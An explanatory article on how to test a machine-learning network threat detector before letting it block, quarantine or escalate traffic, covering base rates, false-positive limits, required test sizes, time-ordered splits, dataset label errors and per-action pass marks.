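# Testing a Machine-Learning Threat Detector Before It Can Block, Quarantine or Escalate Network Traffic

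## How a detector's output becomes a block, a quarantine or an escalation

Threat detection means examining network traffic, files and the behaviour of computers for signs of attack. In *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scarfone and Mell (2007) distinguish intrusion detection systems, which automate this work, from intrusion prevention systems, which can also try to stop what they find. According to the guide, administrators can usually switch the prevention features off, so a single setting may determine whether a product only reports what it finds or also tries to stop it.

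A machine-learning detector is a model that has learned from data to score traffic, files or behaviour for signs of attack. Its score can lead the defence to block the traffic, quarantine a computer or account, or escalate the case to a person. Hoffman (2021) writes in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* that models might respond to attacks in real time without close human supervision, but that a model that detects 99 percent of malicious software can still fail against a file that an attacker has disguised to fool it. The tests a model needs before it is allowed to act depend on how its output is turned into an action.

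### One connection, from packets to action

Suppose an office workstation connects to a server outside the company. The data travels in packets, small chunks that each carry a header with the addresses of the sender and receiver. A sensor at the edge of the network reads the headers as the packets pass.

Equipment then condenses the packets into flow records. *Specification of the IP Flow Information Export (IPFIX) Protocol* (Claise, Trammell and Aitken, 2013), the internet standard for transmitting these records, defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during a certain time and share certain properties. The five traditional properties are the source and destination addresses, the source and destination ports (numbers that computers use to match traffic to programs) and the transport protocol. These describe one direction of traffic, so the workstation's connection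 produces two flows, one out and one back. Each record holds the identifying properties and some measurements, such as the total number of bytes, but typically not the contents of the messages.

Standard learning algorithms need a fixed-length list of values, called features. For flow data, *Machine Learning for Computer Security Detection Systems*, a guide by Beaugnon and Chifflier, researchers at the French national cybersecurity agency, suggests the bytes and packets sent and received, along with totals such as the number of addresses a machine has contacted. Suppose the workstation sent 48 megabytes and received 0.3 over 20 minutes, starting at 3 a.m., in an exchange with an address that no other machine in the company has ever contacted. Its features might then be (48, 0.3, 20, 3, 0).

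The model combines those five numbers into a single score, say 0.93, meant as the probability that the connection is malicious. If the model is well calibrated, about 93 in 100 connections with that score are attacks, but calibration can't be assumed. The system raises an alert only if the score exceeds a threshold set by the security administrators. If they have set thresholds of 0.80 for escalation and 0.98 for blocking, the system sends this connection to an analyst. With a blocking threshold of 0.90, it would block the connection instead.

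The thresholds, response rules and timing therefore need testing along with the model. Timing matters because equipment often finishes a flow record only after the connection has ended. A block at that point comes too late to stop the 48-megabyte transfer, but it can stop the next connection to the same address.

### What the detection methods put out

A signature, which is a written pattern for a known threat, either matches or doesn't, rather than producing a score. According to *Rules Format*, the rule manual for the open-source detection engine Suricata, each rule begins with an action, which can be to raise an alert, pass the packet without further inspection, drop the packet and raise an alert, or reject it with an error message to the sender. The person who writes the rule therefore chooses the response in advance, and anyone can read the rule to see what it will do. The weakness of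 signatures is that they match too literally. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a signature for an attachment named "freepics.exe", which an attacker defeats by renaming the file "freepics2.exe".

A supervised classifier learns from examples that people have labelled malicious or benign. It usually computes a probability, but a product may show the customer only the label. *An Assessment of ML-Powered Security Appliances for Situational Awareness* (Fallon and Shimeall, 2021) advises buyers to find out which they will get, because this limits how they can evaluate the product later. A buyer who sees only "malicious" cannot adjust the probability threshold for that label or check whether the probabilities are reliable.

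An anomaly detector builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks, then outputs a measure of how far current activity differs from it. If web traffic normally takes 13 percent of a network's bandwidth in working hours, a figure from Scarfone and Mell, a much larger share sets off an alert. An alert that activity is unusual does not establish that it is malicious. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files may not have run while the detector was learning the profile, in which case it will look like an intrusion when it does run.

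A language-model agent is a large language model with access to tools, such as a log search or the command that isolates a computer. It outputs text, which may be a written verdict with reasons or a request to run one of the tools. This output may not include a score to set a threshold on. An operator can ask for one, but an answer of "0.9" is also generated text, and no one knows how reliable it is until someone has compared such numbers with what turned out to be true. In practice, an agent's permissions limit what it can do. They specify which tools it can use, on which machines, and whether a person has to approve.

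Commercial products mix these methods. Automatic attack disruption, a feature of Microsoft's Defender security products, uses graph models, decision trees, neural networks and small language models, according to Microsoft's documentation. It combines signals from computers, user accounts, email and applications into a single incident before it acts. For a product like that, a test score for any one model is of little use in predicting the final action.

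### The four outcomes

Suppose a company's network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. The base rate, meaning the share of all flows that are attacks, is one in 10,000. The company's detector flags 900 of the malicious flows and 9,999 legitimate ones.

| | Detector flags the flow | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** (1,000) | True positive: 900 | False negative, a missed attack: 100 |
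| **Legitimate** (9,999,000) | False positive: 9,999 | True negative: 9,989,001 |

Two rates summarise the table, one for each row:

- True positive rate = true positives ÷ all malicious flows = 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90%
- False positive rate = false positives ÷ all legitimate flows = 9,999 ÷ 9,999,000 = 0.1%

With attacks this rare, false alarms outnumber true ones by eleven to one, even though both figures look respectable. Beaugnon and Chifflier warn that some people use "false alarm rate" to mean the false positive rate, while others use it to mean the share of alerts that are false, which is a very different number. They also point out that nobody can compute the false positive rate on a live network, because the true number of benign events is unknown. It has to be measured on labelled data.

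Raising the threshold makes the detector flag fewer flows, so there are fewer false positives and more missed attacks. Lowering it does the reverse. According to Scarfone and Mell, many organisations choose to miss fewer attacks and accept more false positives, which means more work for analysts. That choice makes sense while a person reads each alert. Once alerts trigger blocking automatically, a false positive disrupts whoever was using the connection, so a threshold that suited the analysts may be quite wrong for blocking.

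### Three control actions and the harm each can do

| Control action | Speed | Reach | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Under a second, if the device sits in the path of the traffic | From one connection to a whole service | Staff can lift the block, but lost connections stay lost |
| Quarantine | Seconds to minutes | One computer or account, and all it does on the network | Staff can release it, or a time limit can end it |
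| Escalate | Minutes to hours, depending on the queue | No effect on traffic | Nothing to undo, but the analyst's time is gone |

The blocking actions Scarfone and Mell describe range from ending a single connection, to refusing everything from a given address or user account, to cutting off all access to the targeted computer or service. A false block is a block or quarantine that hits legitimate traffic or a healthy machine, and the harm it does depends heavily on where it falls in that range. Dropping one web request may delay a user by a few seconds. Blocking the address of the company's payment processor stops every sale until someone notices. Even a correct block can harm legitimate users, since many people may share one address.

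Quarantine applies to a machine or an account. Microsoft announced a preview of automatic device isolation in May 2026 and has published a timeline from one customer, the direct-selling company QNET, where an attacker was using a legitimate Windows tool to fetch malicious code. Two detection engines raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software took 102 seconds to correlate the alerts and choose isolation, and another 26 seconds to carry it out, finishing at 09:25:28. The isolated computer could reach only Defender's management service. Microsoft picked this single success, so it is decent evidence of speed but no evidence of how often the system isolates the wrong machine.

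Isolation runs for a limited time, and staff can end it early. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that they can release a device or re-enable an account from a control panel once they have finished investigating. Releasing a device restores its connection, but doesn't recover an afternoon's lost work or an overnight job that failed because the machine was offline.

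Escalation does not harm the traffic, but it takes analysts' time. An analyst might spend fifteen minutes closing a needless case, and Beaugnon and Chifflier describe how a flood of meaningless alarms leaves operators less time for those that matter. Even when an escalation is justified, the attack continues while the alert waits in the queue. At QNET, the attacker's code was already running when the first alerts appeared.

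When the detector misses an attack, it triggers none of the three actions. On the imagined network, it misses 100 malicious flows a day, which proceed unless another defence stops them. Holding back automatic action therefore has its own risk, and a fair test has to measure both missed attacks and false alarms.

### What a gate is, and who can hold it

A gate is a test with a pass mark fixed beforehand, which a system must meet before it gets a given power to act. On the imagined network, for example, the detector might have to flag at least 80 percent of an agreed set of attacks before it may quarantine workstations automatically. Over two weeks of ordinary traffic, it would also have to select no more than one healthy workstation a day for quarantine. If it missed either mark, it would continue escalating to people. These numbers are invented, and another company might choose others, but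 any company should write its numbers down before seeing the results and withhold the power if the detector fails. Passing this gate would let the detector quarantine only workstations. Quarantining servers or blocking traffic at the network's edge would require separate gates.

People easily confuse a gate, which sets a pass mark the detector must meet before it is given a power such as blocking, with other kinds of evidence. A benchmark score measures how a model did on a shared dataset, but it has no pass mark and no power depends on it. In a penetration test, hired specialists try to break into an organisation's systems. The resulting list of weaknesses may include a way past the detector, but not how many legitimate connections the detector would cut off in normal use. Monitoring after release covers a system that already has the power, so operators learn of a false block from the people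 it affected. Any of these can inform a gate or lead someone to take a power away. So can shadow mode, in which the detector runs on live traffic and only records what it would have done.

The vendor is often the first to decide whether a detector may act. Microsoft states that it runs new Defender detectors in an audit mode before broad release, and gradually deploys only those that meet strict quality requirements. For containment actions, it claims a confidence level of 99 percent or higher, defining confidence as precision, the share of detections that are correct. The figure is more credible because it comes from production data, but Microsoft itself decides which detections were correct. Precision also does not account for missed attacks, so a detector that acted only on the most obvious attacks could reach 99 percent while letting most attacks through.

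A buyer can also delay automatic action until the detector passes the buyer's own test, if the product allows it. Microsoft lets customers set an automation level for each group of devices, but attack disruption acts without manual approval even under the level called "Semi". To keep a group out of automatic containment, the customer has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices. A cautious buyer could still use that setting during testing.

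Scarfone and Mell wrote in 2007 that thorough hands-on testing was often infeasible because of the resources it required and the lack of any standard method or test suite. They advised buyers to combine several sources, including vendor information, outside reviews and tests in a laboratory or on a real network, and to be wary of figures given without an explanation of how they were produced. NIST has not replaced their guide. It released a draft revision in 2012 but later retired the draft, according to the guide's official record. In 2021, Fallon and Shimeall of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute still found no broadly accepted way to evaluate a defence based on artificial intelligence. Their own procedure has buyers record which actions a product takes by itself and on what systems. That record is useful preparation for deciding whether to let a detector act, but the procedure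 doesn't set a standard the detector must meet.

An independent laboratory can test several products against the same attacks, and it has no sale that depends on the result. However, it lacks the buyer's traffic, where the false blocks will happen. A laboratory result can support the decision to let a detector block, quarantine or escalate traffic on a particular network, but the buyer has the best reason to set the pass mark because the buyer bears the consequences.

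## How many false blocks each action can afford

The false positive rate that an organisation can tolerate depends heavily on how rare attacks are. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful an intrusion detector can be. He used the example of a medical test that is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy ones. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill, because the 1 percent of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is when interpreting a positive result.

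### The base-rate calculation

Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are right:

P(attack | alarm) = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the detection rate (also called the true positive rate) and f is the false positive rate.

Axelsson applied the rule to a small office whose computers write a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day and ten records per intrusion, so two of every 100,000 ten-record events are hostile. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, its false positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At that rate, a detector that catches only 70 percent of intrusions is right in 58 percent of its alarms. If the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent of alarms are right, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

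The same thing happens on the invented network. If the detector caught 95 percent of attacks instead of 90, with its false positive rate still at 0.1 percent, it would raise 950 true alarms a day and the same 9,999 false ones. Only 8.7 percent of its alarms would be correct, and catching every attack would raise that to only 9.1 percent.

For nine in ten blocks to be right, the detector can make one false block for every nine correct ones. With 950 correct blocks, that allows about 106 false ones among 9,999,000 legitimate flows, a rate of roughly 1 in 100,000. (The match with Axelsson's figure is a coincidence, since his base rate and his target were both lower.) The general formula, where p is the share of blocks that must be right, is:

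f = d × b ÷ (1 − b) × (1 − p) ÷ p

To match the 99 percent precision Microsoft claims for its containment actions, the detector can make only about ten false blocks a day, or one per million flows.

It is less clear whether detectors can reach such rates. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), Axelsson doubted that even rule-based systems could achieve a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of all attacks. A year later he compared published results and found that some signature-based detectors came close to that rate, while several other systems had rates ten to a thousand times too high. In *HIDBench* (2026), a test of language models as intrusion detectors on individual computers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 1.407 percent of benign events on one dataset. That is about 1,400 times the blocking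 target above, though the model is now old and events on a computer aren't network flows.

In contrast, Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak signals from a large volume of alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees, and their model detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. However, the model sorted alerts that other tools had already raised, and attacks are probably much more common among alerts than in raw traffic. Filtering in stages is a sensible way to raise the base rate of attacks before any tool is allowed to block traffic.

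### Why accuracy and ROC curves mislead

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct. The detector with 9,999 false alarms and 50 missed attacks is wrong 10,049 times in 10 million, so its accuracy is 99.90 percent. A detector that never raised an alarm would be wrong only 1,000 times and score 99.99 percent.

Accuracy also combines false alarms and missed attacks into one number. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that a lower false alarm rate may come with better detection or with more missed attacks, and that accuracy alone can't distinguish the two cases. A useful comparison needs the false alarm rate and the detection rate from the same detector, at the same threshold, on the same data.

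Researchers often report the area under a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve instead. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area under it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. Imagine two detectors:

- Detector A catches 80 percent of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, then improves slowly as the threshold drops. Its area is about 0.90.
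- Detector B catches only 1 percent at that rate, but every attack once the false positive rate reaches 1 in 1,000. Its area is above 0.999.

At the false positive rate needed for blocking, detector A would stop 800 of the day's 1,000 malicious flows, while detector B would stop 10. B still looks nearly perfect by area under the ROC curve because false positive rates below 1 in 100,000 take up only 0.001 percent of the horizontal axis and contribute almost nothing to the area.

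For live use, Beaugnon and Chifflier recommend the false discovery rate, the share of alarms that are false. In a laboratory, this measure can make a detector look much better than it would in live use. If half the test set were attacks, a detector that catches 95 percent of attacks with a 0.1 percent false positive rate would be right in 99.9 percent of its alarms, compared with 8.7 percent on the invented network.

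A gate can avoid this by requiring a minimum detection rate at a fixed, very low false positive rate. For example, the detector might have to catch 80 percent of an agreed set of attacks at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The team should choose the threshold on one dataset and run the gate on another, because a threshold tuned to the test data will make the detector look better than it is.

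The base rate used to set the mark is a guess. If the network had 100 malicious flows a day instead of 1,000, a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would leave fewer than half the blocks correct. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends calculating precision across a plausible range of base rates, and separately for different requested actions where the rates differ. The paper is about defences against deception and faked media, but this advice also works for network blocking.

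### How much traffic a test needs

If a detector has a false positive rate of f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n independent benign flows is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5 percent when n is about 3 ÷ f, which statisticians call the rule of three. A test on about 300,000 independent benign flows with no false alarms therefore supports, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the false positive rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Supporting a claim of at most 1 in a million takes about 3 million such flows.

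Allowing one false alarm raises the required sample from 300,000 flows to about 474,000, and allowing two raises it to about 630,000. Even a detector with a false-alarm rate one-tenth of the limit has about a one in four chance of raising at least one false alarm in 300,000 flows. The team should therefore fix both the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. If it extends the test whenever the result is disappointing, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

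The hypothetical network carries 300,000 flows in about 43 minutes. To label them, analysts only have to investigate the flows the detector flags. They can treat the rest as benign because only one flow in 10,000 is an attack, so any missed attacks would barely change the calculated false-positive rate.

The difficulty is independence. A backup program that opens thousands of similar connections every night may cause no false alarms or thousands of them, so those connections amount to something closer to one piece of evidence. Survey statisticians handle this by dividing the sample size by a design effect:

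design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of flows per computer, and ρ is the correlation between errors on flows from the same computer. Suppose 2,000 computers each produce 5,000 flows a day and ρ is only 0.01. The design effect is about 51, so the day's 10 million flows provide about as much information as 196,000 independent ones, which isn't enough. Adding a second day from the same computers raises that equivalent number to only 198,000 if the correlation stays the same. More computers would help, and so would a longer period if it includes different activity, such as a month-end close or a software rollout.

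Real alerts arrive in clumps. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studied 115 million network alerts from a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, 7.1 million alerts there were benign triggers, which correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation. Outside security firms running tests and audits caused 2.7 million of them, mostly in early 2022, and logging failures caused another 2.6 million. A short trial at a quiet time would have missed most of these alerts.

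### Pass marks by action

Each organisation has to work out its own acceptable false positive rate from its traffic and the harm each action can do. The limits below are invented for the network with 1,000 malicious flows a day and assume the company has 20 critical servers. They include one for rate-limiting, which slows traffic without cutting it off.

| Action | Minimum detection rate | Share of actions that must be right | False actions allowed | Maximum false positive rate |
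|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 95% | Half | 950 a day | About 1 in 10,500 flows |
| Rate-limit | 90% | Three in four | 300 a day | About 1 in 33,000 flows |
| Block | 80% | Nine in ten | 89 a day | About 1 in 112,000 flows |
| Isolate a critical server | 80% | Set by the yearly limit instead | 1 a year across all 20 | 1 in 7,300 server-days |

The false-block limit is slightly stricter than 1 in 100,000 because a higher threshold usually catches fewer attacks, which leaves fewer correct blocks to offset the false ones. Even so, 89 false blocks a day may be far too many for some businesses. A company that could tolerate only ten a day would need a rate of about 1 in a million, whatever share of its blocks were correct.

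For escalation, the highest tolerable share of false alarms is probably half. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false. The limit may well need to be lower to save analysts' time. *ADR* (2026) describes a company's detector for AI agent sessions, where analysts labelled 49 percent of alerts as false positives, 34 percent as true and 17 percent as correct but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testing. That may be tolerable when a person reviews each alert, but if the same alerts had triggered blocks, about two-thirds of the blocks would have stopped harmless activity.

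Isolating a critical server needs a different unit because it affects the whole machine. Axelsson warned that his calculation depended on how much data counted as one event, and here the natural unit is one server running for one day. Twenty servers produce 7,300 server-days a year. By the rule of three, showing a rate of at most one false isolation per 7,300 server-days takes about 21,900 server-days without an error. That is three years of testing on twenty servers, and few companies will wait that long. A vendor with many similar customers might be able to supply the evidence sooner, but until someone does, a person should approve each isolation.

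The team also has to decide what counts as an attack for each action. At the supercomputing centre, alerts linked to failed attack attempts outnumbered those linked to successful attacks by about 3,500 to one. Blocking the source of a failed password-guessing attempt is correct, but isolating the targeted server would be a mistake because nothing has happened to it, so the gates for these two actions need different lists of "malicious" examples.

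An automatic blocker can fall far short of a nine-in-ten mark even when its designers mean it to be cautious. The centre's blocker acted only on patterns in which staff had high confidence, and it handled 44.9 percent of alerts without an analyst. But Yang and colleagues found that benign triggers within that group accounted for 17.5 percent of all alerts, or about 39 percent of those the blocker handled. Some of these were scans by security firms working for the centre, so the figure is a poor measure of the damage done.

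Waiting for more evidence is one way to meet a stricter standard. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms, because acting on every alarm is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Suppose the defence waits for a second detector to raise an alarm, and that detector also has 95 percent detection and a 0.1 percent false positive rate. If the two detectors' errors were independent, both would flag about 90 percent of attacks but only one benign flow in a million, and about 99 percent of the double alarms would be right. The gain largely disappears if the same benign traffic, such as an odd backup job, sets off both detectors. Any real attack also continues during the wait.

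### The worst-hit group

The average false-block rate can be acceptable even when nearly all the false blocks fall on one service. If all 89 permitted false blocks fell on a payroll service with 20,000 flows a day, it would lose about one connection in 225, and the network as a whole would still meet its limit. Similarly, in September 2026 Microsoft Defender's link checker marked ordinary Google links as malware and shut users out of their own searches, according to WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026). Its error rate across all the links it checks may still have been tiny.

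*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), an audit of how researchers evaluate intrusion detectors, distinguishes pooled precision, which gives more weight to systems with more alerts, from a simple mean, which weights each system equally. Neither average shows the worst case, so the blocking gate needs a second limit, for example that no service or user group may lose more than 1 in 10,000 of its legitimate flows. To show that it meets this limit, each group has to supply at least 30,000 independent flows without a false block. Traffic from groups too small to do so can stay on escalation.

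### Whether quick reversal makes a false block cheap

A false block does less harm if staff can undo it within minutes. The total harm is roughly a fixed amount plus the harm per minute times the minutes until release, and fast reversal reduces only the second part. A looser mark than these is reasonable for a block that covers one web connection and expires after 30 seconds, especially since missed attacks also do harm. Four of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues matched against alerts had triggered no network alert.

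Reversing an action quickly doesn't reduce the fixed harm, and nobody can reverse a mistake until someone notices it. In spring 2026 a Defender update quarantined two root certificates, which computers use to check that websites and software are genuine, and labelled them as severe malware. A later update restored them, and iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026) called the fix easy. By then the apparent infection had already alarmed users. The error may also return after each release if nobody corrects its cause, and an attacker may learn to trigger it.

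Fixing the cause of a false block can leave a gap in detection. Maintainers often stop false alarms by adding an exclusion, an instruction to ignore a certain kind of activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that such exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An attacker whose activity fits an old exclusion could then pass unnoticed long after the original false block.

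Published cost models don't show how far a company can relax its pass mark when blocks are quick to reverse. *From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo et al., 2026) estimates the economics of using language models in security operations by multiplying analysts' time by their hourly cost. It finds that the cost of errors matters less than how accurate and autonomous the model is. But it leaves out the work of containing an attack, because that work varies by site, involves other teams and can last weeks, so the finding doesn't cover the cost of cutting off a healthy server. A company that wants to relax its pass mark should time some reversals during testing, from the moment of the block until the affected service works again, and estimate what the interruption would cost.

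## Whether test results carry over to the live network

Passing a test shows only that a detector works on traffic like the test traffic. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) explains why machine learning struggles to find new attacks on a network. A live network keeps producing kinds of activity that were not in the training data, and a closed-world test does not include them.

KDD-Cup99, one of the first public intrusion datasets, came from an evaluation sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to *Network Intrusion Detection*, McHugh pointed out problems with it in 2000, Tavallaee et al. analysed them further in 2009, and a revised dataset, NSL-KDD, fixed some of them.

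Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from the leading security conferences of the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper, and every paper had at least three of the mistakes. In 90 percent of the papers, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73 percent, the model was trained with information that would not be available in practice.

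### Training on the future

Researchers often test a detector by ten-fold cross-validation. They shuffle the data, cut it into ten parts, and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine. If an attack tool appeared in March and changed in September, shuffling puts some of the September samples in the training data. A real detector trained in March could not have learned from them.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on Android malware detection. They ran two published classifiers, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. They first used cross-validation, then trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the work to 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018 and replaced MaMaDroid with a neural network, DeepDrebin.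 The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate. A perfect classifier scores 1.

| Study | Classifier | Shuffled data | Train first, test later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendlebury and colleagues | Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| Pendlebury and colleagues | MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Kan and colleagues | Drebin | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Kan and colleagues | DeepDrebin | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Both studies set three rules for a fair test. All training data must be older than all test data, the benign and malicious samples must come from the same period, and the test set must have a realistic share of malware. The second rule is easy to overlook, but if the malware is older than the benign apps, a classifier can learn to tell old apps from new ones. Mismatched periods can raise or lower a score. They raised MaMaDroid's from 0.32 to 0.65 in the first study and lowered Drebin's from 0.47 to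 0.30 in the larger one.

These are old results about phone apps, and the drop is not always so steep. Kan and colleagues found less change over time in Windows programs and PDF files. *VX-One* (Santillana, 2026) describes a small neural network trained on 46 weeks of program files and tested on later weeks. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but catching 95 percent of the malicious files meant flagging 1.2 percent of the harmless ones, which is far too many for automatic blocking.

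In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a popular dataset of network traffic recorded over five days in 2017. Zaro trained three models on the earliest 70 percent of each type of traffic and tested them on the rest. Detection fell by less than four percentage points compared with a random split, but the false positive rate rose from the intended 1 percent to between 1.4 and 1.6 percent. The same relative rise could turn the 89 false blocks a day allowed on the invented network into about 140. Five days is a short period, and the training data still included every attack type. Santillana found a much larger drop after holding out whole days.

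### Copies and wrong labels

A password-guessing attack might open 5,000 nearly identical connections. If a team randomly assigns 70 percent of all flows to training, about 3,500 of those connections go into training and 1,500 into the test. The detector then scores about 1,500 detections just for recognising near-copies of connections it was trained on.

CIC-IDS2017 also contains many exact duplicates. Zaro removed 384,746, about 18 percent of the flows. The random split still put similar flows from the same attack in both the training and test sets, and all four models in the main experiment detected at least 99.9 percent of known attacks. Zaro treats those detection rates as an upper limit. The newer *Payload-Aware Intrusion Detection with CMAE and Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar kind of split. It divides the same dataset 80/20 with the same mix of classes in each part, so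 every attack class in the test set also appears in training. Assigning each whole session, or each whole day, to either training or testing keeps copies from appearing in both.

The labels in CIC-IDS2017 were also unreliable. Its creators simulated attacks and used a program called CICFlowMeter to turn the recorded packets into flows with about 80 features. Zaro reports that an audit in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen) found systematic errors in both the flows and the labels. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) extended the audit to a successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Researchers have since repaired or rewritten CICFlowMeter and rerun it on the original packets, according to *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025).

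Some problems remain after the repairs. Santillana fixed garbled text in the web-attack labels of one audited version and found that recalculated flow times differed from the original recording by up to about ten hours. Errors that large could invalidate a time-ordered split. The corrected data also marks some attacks as "attempted", and its creators recommend counting those as benign. That choice is better suited to deciding whether a detector may isolate than whether it may block. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) warns that it is hard to tell from published scores which detector is better, because several versions of the data are in circulation, some with whole classes removed.

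Even rare label errors can make a good detector fail a strict test. Suppose a team tests on 300,000 flows labeled benign and allows no false alarms. If one label in 10,000 is wrong, the set contains 30 attacks, and a detector that correctly flags any of them fails. This is another reason for analysts to investigate every flagged flow. They should also keep doubtful cases in the test set, because removing them makes the test unrepresentative, as Arp and colleagues point out.

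### Attack shares and test-bed clues

Public datasets usually contain a much higher share of attacks than real traffic does. On one day of CIC-IDS2017, attacks made up 41 percent of flows, and Santillana estimated that 99.8 percent of the alarms from a signature engine combined with a neural network would be correct. On another day, when attacks made up 0.5 percent of flows, the estimate for the same system was 55.2 percent. Part of that drop came from a higher false positive rate, but even at the first day's rate, only about three-quarters of the alarms would have been correct.

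An unrealistic share of malware in the data can also hide the effect of time. In the first *TESSERACT* study, MaMaDroid scored 0.32 when it was trained on earlier data and tested with a realistic share of malware. It scored 0.96 on the same years when malware made up 90 percent of both the training and test data.

A detector may also learn clues that identify the test bed instead of the attack. Arp and colleagues examined a two-hour recording of a small Wi-Fi network as it was infected with Mirai, malware that takes over internet-connected devices. Normal traffic appears to stop when the attack begins, 74 minutes in. They compared Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, with a rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Kitsune caught 88.2 percent of the malicious packets and the rule caught 99.6 percent. The rule's success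 mainly shows how easy the recording was, because the rule would probably not catch Mirai on a busy network, where the attack would be a tiny part of the traffic.

In a second case from the same paper, the team combined harmless apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and Drebin's detection rate was 96.4 percent. The web address of Google's store was one of Drebin's five strongest signs that an app was harmless. When the malicious apps also came from Google's store, the detection rate fell to 84.6 percent.

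A buyer can check for such clues by running a very simple rule, such as one that counts packets, on the same test. If the rule does as well as the product, the test is too easy to justify letting the product block traffic.

### Attacks missing from training

The clearest recent evidence comes from Zaro, who retrained each detector without one family of attacks, such as port scans or password guessing, and then tested it on that family. Zaro repeated this for six families, and the averages are below. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while the other two models are neural networks.

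| Model | Known attacks, CIC-IDS2017 | Withheld families, CIC-IDS2017 | Withheld families, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 76.2% | 83.3% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 40.2% | 71.0% |
| 1D-CNN | 99.9% | 25.8% | 28.5% |
| FT-Transformer | 99.9% | 22.8% | Not run |

All these figures are for a false positive rate of about 1 percent, roughly a thousand times the blocking limit on the invented network. At a threshold strict enough for blocking, the detectors would catch the same share of new attacks or a smaller one.

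Individual results differed widely from the averages. Every model caught all the withheld distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines flood a target. This was probably because the training data still included ordinary denial-of-service attacks. XGBoost caught only 4 percent of withheld password-guessing attacks. Chance also affected the results. The random forest caught more than 80 percent of withheld port scans in two training runs and about a quarter in the other three, though the runs differed only in their random sampling.

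Anomaly detectors did worse on new attacks in Zaro's tests, catching 10.5 and 4.6 percent on average, even though they learn only normal traffic and don't need examples of attacks. Normal traffic includes many odd but harmless flows, so an attack has to look stranger than nearly all of them to be caught at a low false positive rate.

Santillana's results on another dataset, UNSW-NB15, look more encouraging, with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.85 for all nine withheld families. For one family it was 0.955, but catching 95 percent of those attacks would have meant flagging 42 percent of benign flows. On CIC-IDS2017, the same design ranked withheld port scans below benign traffic. A single connection from a port scan can look ordinary, and the scan is recognizable by the number of connections it makes over time.

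Both studies are single-author preprints that rely on simulated attacks, so their percentages are poor predictors of how a detector will perform at any particular company. In both, detecting known attacks is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. Zaro also found that a detector can resist small changes to known attacks and still miss new families, so a gate needs separate tests for deliberate evasion.

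### A gate for the live network

The company can use these findings to set four tests that the detector must pass before it may block traffic. The pass marks here are invented. Each test uses the model and threshold the company intends to deploy, except where a threat family is withheld from the training data and the model has to be retrained.

| Test | Data | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Later traffic | Two months recorded after the training data ends | 80% detection in each month |
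| Withheld families | Each group of related attacks removed from training in turn | 40% detection on average, with every group reported |
| The buyer's own traffic | At least two ordinary weeks, including a busy period | At most 1 false block per 112,000 flows, and no more than 1 in 10,000 for any service |
| Ordinary disturbances | The same traffic with packet loss, encryption or new applications | The same false-block limits, and detection down by no more than five points |

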